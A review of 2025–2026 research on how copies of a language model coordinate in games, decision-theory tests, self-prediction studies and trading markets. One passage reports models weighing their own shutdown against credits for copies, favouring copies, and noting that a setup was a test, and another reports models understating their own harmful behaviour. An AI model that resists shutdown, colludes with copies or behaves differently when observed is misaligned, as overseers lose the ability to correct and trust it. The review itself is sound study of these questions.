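Instances of one model differ mainly because of random sampling. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often it draws unlikely words. One different word early in an instance's reasoning can lead it to a different decision. Instances can also have different prompts. An instance that has worked on a task for hours also has a long record of earlier messages and results, called its context, which a new instance lacks.

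For a given prompt, the instances' random draws are independent. But an instance usually doesn't know how often the model makes each choice, so its own choice can still be evidence about what another instance will do, as it was for the twins who didn't know which of two programs they were.

### Matching and differing without communication

The simplest test is whether two instances can give the same answer, or different answers, without communicating. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. Some players had no reason to match anyone. Others were told they would be rewarded either for matching another player's answer or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two people, or two instances of one model, gave the same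 answer.

| | No reason to match | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Instances of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The instances agreed more often than people did in every case, which helped them when they were rewarded for matching and hurt them when they were rewarded for differing. On average, they also responded sensibly to the rewards. Asked to name a positive number, for example, they chose 1 about 6% of the time when they had no reason to match and 79% when they were rewarded for matching. An answer that stands out like this is called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to study agents built on different models.

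Trying to match sometimes made copies agree less often. Two instances of Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 89% of the time when they had no reason to, but only 79% of the time when they were rewarded for it. Instances of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time even when they were rewarded for differing.

Players can differ reliably if they choose at random from a long list. Two players who each pick a month at random agree only one time in twelve. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, yet they still gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time. They did better when the prompt had them list many valid answers and then choose one at random. Raising the temperature also reduced agreement, but in all three conditions, so it made matching harder too.

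When Ballestero and colleagues told the models that the other player was an identical copy, the models mentioned this in their reasoning, but the results hardly changed. The models therefore seem to succeed at matching mostly because they are alike, not because they know they are.

### Cooperation at a stated level of similarity

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. Kundu and colleagues tested whether this changes when the models learn how similar the other player is to them.

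Their prompt included a similarity score between 0% and 100%, defined as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem. They also told the models that each agent was trying to maximise its own points and could see the score. The payoffs were those of the earlier twins' game with one point added to every outcome, so each agent got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Nine models made ten decisions at each of eleven scores.

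Six of the models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, but it went back to always defecting at the highest scores. The oldest model, GPT-4o, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score, and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

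#### How the models reasoned

Kundu and colleagues used another language model to look for 17 kinds of justification in the players' written reasoning. Self-interest was important at every score, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. The models that cooperated therefore seem to have done so because they thought it would earn them more points.

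GPT 5.4 mini used the argument that defenders of CDT give for defecting. At a score of 100%, one instance reasoned that defecting gives a better outcome whatever the other player does, so both players would see this and defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes gave the same argument.

The models also had to decide what a score such as 60% meant. They usually assumed a 60% chance that the other player would choose as they did and a 40% chance that it would defect anyway. Cooperating is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better. A few instead assumed a 40% chance that the other player would do the opposite of what they did. Cooperating is still worth 1.2 points, but defecting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.

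An agent that reasons in the first way should cooperate at any score above 50%, while one that reasons in the second way should cooperate only above 75%. Two models that apply the same decision theory can therefore switch to cooperating at different scores because they interpret the score differently. At a score of 80%, one instance of Claude Haiku 4.5 used the second interpretation and calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4.

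Several of the models adjusted sensibly when Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no real difference. When cooperation brought the other player a larger benefit, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma started cooperating at much lower scores. But describing the same score as a percentage of difference had more effect than it should have. Claude then always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference. *More at Stake* (2026) found that payoff size had larger effects in repeated dilemmas. When no payoff was above 1, all five of its models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative.

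#### Scores that carry no information

Kundu and colleagues then gave the models various supposed sources for the score, including tests of moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge, and one test of decision theory. The source made little difference to how much the models cooperated. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score compared two sequences of coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either agent. DeepSeek and Gemma usually identified these scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People can make similar mistakes. In a 2004 experiment, they were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

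A false score can also do harm. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and both do very badly if neither swerves. When given a score of 0%, Gemma always drove straight. Some of the models reasoned that a completely different player would not make the same move. But if two instances of Gemma received this score, they would both drive straight and crash.

These games show how a model uses a belief about similarity, but not whether it can form a correct one, because the prompt supplies the figure. A model that cooperates when told the similarity is 90% has done so without predicting anything about its copy.

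Kundu and colleagues had models judge one another's similarity from their answers and explanations on four tests. The models tended to rate each other as more alike than their answers suggested. On a test of expert knowledge, pairs of models gave such different answers that they nearly always defected when the similarity score was their actual rate of agreement, and they earned an average of 1.02 points. When the score came from the models' own judgements, they cooperated more, partly because they overestimated their similarity, and earned an average of 1.62.

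#### Judging similarity from past play

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, gave agents no similarity score, so the agents had to judge similarity from records of past play, either against each other or against the same computer-controlled opponents. Agents that planned optimally settled on cooperation consistently. Meulemans and colleagues explain this by treating them as embedded agents, described earlier, which take their own decision to cooperate as evidence about what a similar partner will decide.

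Using records of past play comes closer to real anticipation than reading a score does. But agents that have already played each other may cooperate for a more ordinary reason, such as expecting a partner who cooperated before to do so again. Records of play against other opponents are better evidence of similarity reasoning, because the two agents have no history together. Kundu and colleagues point out that either kind of record also lets an agent build a detailed picture of the other player, which their single score was meant to prevent.

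### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues turned the models' most common way of reasoning into a formal concept, which they call a similarity equilibrium. Suppose both players in a symmetric game follow strategy s, and one considers switching to s′. It expects the other player to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise to stay with s. The strategy s is an equilibrium if no switch looks profitable:

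u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s) for every s′

As before, u(x, y) is a player's payoff for choosing x when the other chooses y. If b is 0, the other player never switches, and the condition is the same as for a Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the players always switch together, so they must make Hofstadter's superrational choice, the strategy that is best when both follow it.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player that switches from mutual defection to cooperation expects 2b points instead of 1. A player that switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b points instead of 2. So only mutual cooperation is stable when b is above 1/2, and only mutual defection is stable when b is below 1/2. Gemini's behaviour came closer to this sharp change at b = 1/2 with more reasoning effort.

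Here b differs from the agreement probability q. Two agents that always defect agree every time, so q is 1, but b may still be 0 if neither would switch to cooperation if the other did.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar, earlier concept. Its agents choose a policy that specifies how to act at each measured level of difference between the two players' policies. Kundu and colleagues' concept is simpler, but under it some games have no equilibrium at intermediate values of b. Kundu and colleagues also acknowledge that a CDT agent would reject their concept.

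Similarity doesn't help either player win a symmetric bet. In such a bet, u(s, s) and u(s′, s′) are both zero, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ (1 − b) × u(s′, s). For any b below 1, this is equivalent to the condition for a Nash equilibrium. At b = 1, every strategy is an equilibrium because exact copies break even.

### Shared reasoning or concern for a copy

A model might treat another agent differently simply because that agent is a copy of it. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models play repeated games in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund. Telling a model that it was playing against itself, rather than against another AI agent, changed how much it contributed.

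In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel separated the effect of shared identity from that of shared reasoning. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other player's choices were correlated with their own in the same way. Cooperation depended on whether the model expected the other player to reach the same conclusion.

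An agent might help a copy of itself because it cares about the copy, because it expects a favour in return, or because it expects copies to choose alike. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these motives using what models do rather than the reasons they give.

In one simulated environment, each instance earned credits by doing tasks and paid 10 credits per round for its upkeep. The platform shut down any instance whose balance fell below zero. The model chose between packages of tasks that benefited itself or another instance. In two versions, the other instance had a full copy of the model's context, and the prompts differed only in whether they called it a "continuation" or a "fork". Both would be equally easy to predict and equally useful as partners, so a model that treats them differently must have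 some other motive.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued a credit for a continuation or a fork as much as a credit for itself, but it treated the two differently when shutdown was involved. It often let its own instance shut down so that a continuation could receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did this for a fork. It was also quite willing to let a continuation shut down in exchange for 100 credits for itself, as if only their combined total mattered. Perrault and Wilder conclude that it has some concern for instances it regards as close to itself. It also gave more to other instances when future partners could see its choices, which suggests that concern for its reputation influenced them.

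GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost every instance, even those with different weights, and making its choices public had little effect. The main exception was that Fable was more willing to let an instance shut down if that instance spent its spare credits on video games.

Perrault and Wilder tested whether models rely on their copies choosing alike. They told the models that they were in an evaluation that would run many times, and that success was measured by a model's average earnings in credits. If copies all help one another, they all gain. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 instead became less cooperative. Only Fable started to favour its continuations and forks over other models. It also became more willing to let copies of itself shut down for credits.

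Perrault and Wilder see this as a sign that Fable was coordinating with the agents that behaved most like it. But credits that Fable gives to a copy may also count towards the average for its own model. If Fable understood the instructions that way, it had a reason to help copies even if it could not predict what they would do.

The experiment is also limited because some models said in their reasoning that the situation was a test or a simulation. GLM did so in 19% of the sampled responses to the basic version and 46% of those to the version that openly described an evaluation. Perrault and Wilder also say that small changes in framing can greatly change how current models behave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* objects more broadly that toy experiments with current models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will act in real settings.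 It recommends studying particular properties of agents instead.

### Which decision theory models favour

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a benchmark of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. It includes 130 questions about attitudes, whose answers can agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither. More capable models tended to give answers more favourable to EDT. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

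Models may choose a different theory when the question is open-ended. In August 2026, researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each which decision theory is correct, and both chose functional decision theory (FDT) every time. Yet in Perrault and Wilder's repeated evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly took credits for itself even when the other instance was its copy. The theory a model chooses when asked may therefore not predict its behaviour well.

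#### How training on copies can reward defection

The same researchers showed that training can change these attitudes. They trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the twins' prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. For each version, the model produced 16 responses, and the researchers graded each one by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training then made responses with above-average grades more likely and the rest less likely.

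Suppose eight of the 16 responses cooperate. The grades are:

- **Cooperating:** the response meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and earns (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15 = −0.07.
- **Defecting:** the response meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, and earns (8 × 2)/15 = 1.07.

The group's average is 0.5, so training favours defection. The same happens with any mix of cooperation and defection, because a defecting response earns 17/15, or about 1.13 points, more than a cooperating one in the same group. If all 16 responses make the same choice, they all receive the average grade and training has no effect. The average falls from 1 to 0 as defection spreads, but this doesn't affect training because each response is compared only with others in its group. Like a CDT agent, this method compares the two moves while keeping the other players' choices fixed.

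After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the benchmark's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. Before training, Kimi never agreed in 20 attempts that it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma. Afterwards it agreed 18 times. But its new view depended a good deal on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether an online community known to favour cooperation was recommending irrational behaviour, Kimi still answered no all 20 times.

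The researchers designed this training to make the effect easy to detect. They think developers are very unlikely to train their products on games that so closely resemble the twins' dilemma. Other training with several agents might push models towards CDT more weakly and less consistently, and later training might reverse the effect. The researchers had no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

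### Predicting one's own answers

None of these games directly tests whether a model can forecast what it or its copy will do. In 2024, Felix Binder and co-authors trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains that they counted a model as introspecting if it predicted its own answers better than another model with the same information could. Their trained models passed this test, which suggests that a model has access to something about itself that an outsider lacks.

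Later researchers proposed a different explanation, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They argued that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that a model is most similar to itself. They found no further advantage from being the same model. This finding matters for whether models can introspect, but less for betting, since a copy that predicts well because it is similar can still profit from its forecast.

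A separate experiment described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* supports the idea that models have some self-knowledge. Researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when choosing between options, then asked the models how much weight they gave each feature. The answers correlated at about 0.5 with the true weights, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Models without this training could not guess the weights. However, the trained models may have learned facts about their preferences during training, without observing how they make decisions.

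*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) cites a finding that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than other models predict it, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence is mixed. It describes a study in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

#### Forecasts by the model and by outsiders

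In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a larger study of 12 models, using nine sets of behavioural tests. They measured, for example, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and how this varies by subject. They then compared the measurements with several kinds of forecast. The table gives the average correlation for each kind.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
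|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from a record of its behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, from the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast for AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

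The models' forecasts improved with more information, but the models predicted their own behaviour only about as well as that of other models. When they had the exact questions, the correlation between forecast and behaviour was 0.27 for themselves and 0.25 for other models. Frontier models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge. The models also understated how often they would do something harmful, compared with their forecasts for AI agents in general.

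These results don't rule out every advantage for a copy. In some of the tests, most models behaved in much the same way, so there was little individual behaviour to predict. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model does something across many prompts, while Binder and colleagues tested its answer to a single prompt, which is closer to a bet on one choice.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. This improved some forecasts, but only for the kinds of question used in training. It also changed how the models behaved, so each model's forecasts partly described how it had behaved before training.

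A copy can predict another instance's answer by answering the question itself and assuming that the other will answer the same way, which doesn't require it to know itself well. Suppose the model picks X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time. A single answer matches another instance's answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An outsider who can run the model on the same question 100 times will almost certainly find that X is more common, and betting on X will be right 70% of the time. The copy can do as well only if it can also start further runs.

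## Markets made of instances of one model

Two instances of a model often give the same answer to a question, even if neither knows much about itself. If they trade in a market on ordinary questions, such as whether a statement is true or a share price will rise, they may make the same mistakes because they reason alike. One instance could also predict what the others will buy and trade on that prediction. Nearly all the research so far measures shared mistakes, and very little tests whether an instance can anticipate its copies.

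### An automated market maker

Copies that agree about a question have no reason to bet with one another. By the no-trade theorem, careful copies have no reason to bet even if their information differs. Many experimental markets get around this with an automated market maker, a program that always buys or sells at a price given by a formula. A common choice is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson published in 2003.

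Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a share in the right one eventually pays $1. Let q₁ and q₂ be the numbers of shares that traders hold in each answer. The market maker calculates

C = b × ln(exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b))

and charges a buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of answer 1 is

p₁ = exp(q₁/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b))

The two prices always add up to $1, and a larger b makes them move more slowly.

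With b = 100 and no shares sold yet, each answer costs 50 cents. A copy that buys 50 shares in answer 1 pays $28.09, the increase in C, and raises the price to 62 cents. A second copy that buys another 50 shares pays $33.92 and raises the price to 73 cents. If answer 1 is right, the copies gain $21.91 and $16.08. The market's sponsor pays the winnings, so no human or other copy has to take the other side. In this market the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or $69.31, however many copies trade.

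*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis 2026) notes that a trader that maximises only its expected profit in the current round will trade until the price equals its own probability. If several exact copies put answer 1 at 73%, the first one with enough money moves the price to 73 cents, and the others then expect no profit from trading.

A copy can profit by deliberately anticipating another copy's trade. Suppose the first copy knows that the second will buy 50 shares at any price. It can buy 50 shares for $28.09, wait for the second copy to buy, and then sell its own back to the market maker for $33.92. It makes $5.83 whichever answer is right. That profit comes from the second copy, which pays $33.92 for shares that would have cost it $28.09 if it had traded alone. Together the two copies end up with 50 shares for $28.09, so the program as a whole gains nothing.

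### Ten instances of one small model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) used this scoring rule for markets of ten instances of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Every instance started with $100 and carried its balance from question to question, through 50 questions.

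The instances traded one at a time, in random order, for three rounds per question. Each saw the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence was higher than the answer's price, it spent a share of its money equal to the difference, as a fixed rule required. For example, an instance that was 95% confident when the price was 50 cents would spend 45% of its money.

Begin and colleagues measured how alike the instances were by recording which questions each one got wrong and calculating the correlation for every pair. The average was 0.70, where 1 would mean identical mistakes and 0 unrelated ones. If two instances are each wrong 30% of the time, a correlation of 0.70 means they give the same answer about 87% of the time, compared with 58% if their errors were independent.

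Averaging several forecasts helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If N forecasts are equally reliable and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasts:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten instances, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more instances hardly helps, because the figure cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.43. The formula is only a rough guide to a market, because richer traders have more influence on the price.

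The ten-instance market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, while a single instance was right 70.2% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, and the same market scored 68.0% and 70.4% in two other sets of runs. The market may therefore be no worse than a single instance, but the results don't suggest that it is better. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 instances scored between 66.0% and 69.6%.

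#### What changes the correlation

Begin and colleagues also compared four small models from different developers. The average error correlation was 0.68 between instances of the same model and 0.40 between instances of different models. At 0.40, ten traders provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, so even models from different developers share many misconceptions.

The table shows how temperature and training affected the correlation. Tulu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Preference training, done here with direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair.

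| Model | Error correlation | Ten instances are worth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 71% |
| Llama, temperature 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 69% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0.21 | 3.4 | 62% |
| Small Tulu 3, before preference training | 0.56 | 1.7 | 64% |
| Small Tulu 3, after | 0.80 | 1.2 | 67% |
| Large Tulu 3, before preference training | 0.47 | 1.9 | 68% |
| Large Tulu 3, after | 0.75 | 1.3 | 78% |

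Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the errors much less alike, but mainly by adding new errors. Preference training made the large model's instances more alike and much more accurate, so it improved each trader but reduced the benefit of having ten. Giving instances different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

These figures may not apply to larger models or other kinds of question. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and TruthfulQA focuses on misconceptions that models tend to pick up from the same texts, so the benchmark may exaggerate the correlation.

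#### Traders who bet against the truth

In some markets, Begin and colleagues told some of the agents to identify the true answer and bet against it. With nine of these adversaries and one honest trader, the market was still right 59.6% of the time. When the agents debated the answer instead of trading, accuracy with nine adversaries was 44.0%.

The market was more accurate still when the experiment's software cancelled an adversary's bet if the correct answer already cost more than 65 cents. With eight adversaries, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2%. The software had access to the correct answer and cancelled the bets itself, so no agent decided that a bet was too expensive, although Begin and colleagues describe this as adversaries deterring themselves.

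An outsider who knew the model's misconceptions could have profited by betting against them. If ten instances push a wrong answer to 90 cents, the right one costs 10 cents. Nobody in the experiment tried this, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents did not model one another's behaviour.

### Inferring what another trader knows

Galanis's experiment comes closer to testing anticipation, because its traders had to infer what the others knew from their trades. The three traders on each team received private signals about a yes-or-no question and traded under the same scoring rule. Eight of the twelve teams were three instances of one model, and the other four mixed models. Together, the signals always settled the question, so in theory the price of the right answer should have approached 1.

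In the easiest version, each trader saw one of three signals, and the answer was yes if at least two signals were yes. A first trader that saw a yes should buy until "yes" cost 0.75. A second trader that also saw a yes could infer the first trader's signal from that price and buy until the price reached 1.

In the hardest version, each trader saw both of the other traders' signals but not its own, and the answer was yes only if exactly two signals were yes. In fact all three were yes, so the right answer was no. The traders could have worked this out as follows:

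1. The first trader sees two yeses and sets the price of "yes" at 0.5. If it had seen two noes, it would have known the answer was no and taken the price to 0. Everyone can now rule out the case in which signals 2 and 3 are both no.
2. The second trader also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.5. If signal 3 had been no, the second trader would have known that its own signal was yes, making exactly two, and taken the price to 1.
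3. The third trader can therefore infer that signal 3 is yes. It sees that the other two are yes as well, so it takes the price to 0.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026. The median probability on the right answer was almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the third and 0.5 in the hardest. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions. In the hardest version they failed about as often, but their markets more often ended near 0.5 instead of confidently favoring the wrong answer. All three models now have more capable successors, which may not have the same difficulty.

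More capable agents earned more, but each agent earned less as the average capability of its group rose. A capable agent would therefore earn less in a market of equally capable agents than in a market of weaker ones.

This kind of reasoning should be easier for copies than for strangers, because each copy can consider what it would have done with a different signal. Galanis varied the number of rounds, the opening price and whether traders could post comments, but did not vary whether the traders knew they were copies.

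### Instances trading shares with one another

Without an automated market maker, an instance can buy only if another trader wants to sell. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran share markets of this kind with 20 instances of one model. Each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1 per period, equally likely, and cash earned 5% interest. The traders could sell their shares back for 14 at the end. The correct price was therefore 14 throughout, because the average dividend of 0.7 equals 5% interest on 14.

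Prices stayed close to 14 in markets made up only of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or only of GPT-4o, with average squared errors of 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The average squared error was 26 for GPT-3.5 and 430 for the average price in markets of human traders, who are prone to bubbles in this experiment.

Henning and colleagues also ran three markets with four instances of each of six models. The best model's instances finished with an average of 690 and the worst model's with 669. An agent that never traded could expect about 674, so no model made much money from the others. The agents in the single-model markets didn't know who they were trading with, so they couldn't deliberately exploit their similarity.

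Instructions can make instances of one model trade differently. Lopez-Lira (2025) found that language models in a simulated stock market consistently followed their assigned strategies, whether as value investors, momentum traders or market makers.

When the instructions are similar, instances may all take the same side. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, showed 15 agents the same announcement that a company was issuing new shares. Agents in all-Mistral 7B markets only bought in response, and agents in all-Qwen 2.5 7B markets only sold. In markets with five agents from each of three models, trading was entirely one-sided in only 4 of 30 runs. To predict which side the traders would take, someone who knew that they all used one model would also need to know which model it was, or be able to test it on the announcement first.

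The wording of an announcement also affected how often agents traded. When Li and Bandyopadhyay added an explanation to an announcement of layoffs, Mistral agents traded at 75% of opportunities, up from 14%. A company that knows which models its investors use could in principle exploit this. The experiment could not show how profitable that would be, because large standing orders kept the share price between 99.5 and 100.

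#### When the shared information is wrong

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested seven models in 64 trading scenarios. More capable models were more strongly correlated with each other in the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value did not explain. Averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of the variation in this part, because what the models share does not average out. This is also why ten copies count as 1.4 forecasters.

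They then simulated markets in which instances of one model traded alongside agents that placed random orders. When the model received accurate information about a share's value, replacing random traders with more instances brought the price closer to that value. But when every instance also read comments claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, adding instances moved the price further from the share's value. With no random traders left, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline.

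The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured how readily they followed instructions. Someone who wrote such comments could predict which way all the instances would lean, and could trade ahead of them. Ross and colleagues did not include a trader who tried this.

### Evidence from live markets

Live markets provide some evidence that AI models take the same side. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models gave a recommendation on the same stock, all three recommendations were "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96), or 1.03, independent models. The majority was right 59.9% of the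 time, whereas a majority of independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

The high correlation is less surprising than it looks, because three models that nearly always output "buy" will be right together when a stock rises and wrong together when it falls, even if they have nothing else in common. The three are also different models, so the result isn't direct evidence about copies.

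Zhang also describes a trading rule that might profit from the models' rare disagreements. The rule buys a stock when a combination of the three models favours it and sells when DeepSeek's output is "sell". It would have made $5.0 million on purchases of $36.0 million, while following any one model would have lost money. But Zhang developed the rule on the same data, and all the profit came from two stocks, Micron and AMD. Its purchases after Zhang settled on the final version lost $0.44 million.

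#### People who consult the same model

Xiaoxue He studied US share trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 (*When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, 2026). Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during the outages, and share prices moved together less. The strongest market-wide pattern explained 11.4% of price variation during outages, compared with 17.0% at the same times on preceding days. While ChatGPT was available, prices tended to keep falling for several minutes after heavy selling by small investors, then recover over the following days.

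A trader who bought after such a fall might have profited from the shared overreaction, but the study had no data on individual accounts, so it could not identify anyone who did. It also had no data on what people asked ChatGPT. Another study of ChatGPT outages, *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, found that small investors' profits improved relative to those of institutions. In its model, wider use of language models makes trading better informed but also makes errors more alike, so the benefit to market efficiency eventually starts to shrink.

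#### Live prediction markets

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi in early 2026. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8% over 57 days. On Polymarket, where they traded for the last month of the study, they lost an average of 1.1%. Each model had just one account, so the experiment couldn't show how copies would have traded together.

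Automated traders can make money on these exchanges. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, reports that many of Polymarket's most profitable accounts appear to be automated, and that arbitrage traders took about $40 million from the exchange in a year. Arbitrage exploits inconsistent prices. For example, if "Yes" costs 55 cents and "No" costs 40 cents, buying both guarantees a profit of 5 cents. DL News reports that researchers studying arbitrage in prediction markets focused mainly on guaranteed profits like this. Such trades require speed, but not a forecast of what a copy will do.

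### What researchers have not yet measured

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on language-model traders in November 2026. None of the studies it reviewed had applied the standard measures of whether investors crowd into the same trades or have correlated holdings to AI agents in a live market, and none had recorded coordination between agents at different firms. An earlier survey, *Agentic Trading* (2026), describes crowding by agents built on similar models only as "mechanistically plausible".

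Experiments on herding have had mixed results. Ren and colleagues cite Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. They also cite a study in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating they saw, even when it was fake. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) mentions a stress test in which shared prompts led language-model traders to act more alike.

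It is also unclear how reliably a copy could predict another's trades. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that reran financial agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. Frontier models repeated their decisions between 50% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and task. Smaller models repeated theirs almost every time but were only 20–42% accurate. A trader could therefore predict a small model's decisions nearly every time, even when those decisions were wrong.

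Better records of agents' holdings would show whether copies crowd into the same trades, but not why. Two instances may buy the same share because they independently reach the same view, or because one expects the other to buy. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give instances the same information and money, but tell only some of them that the other traders are copies. If the instances that were told bought earlier and then sold to the others at a profit, that would be evidence that they anticipated the others' choices.
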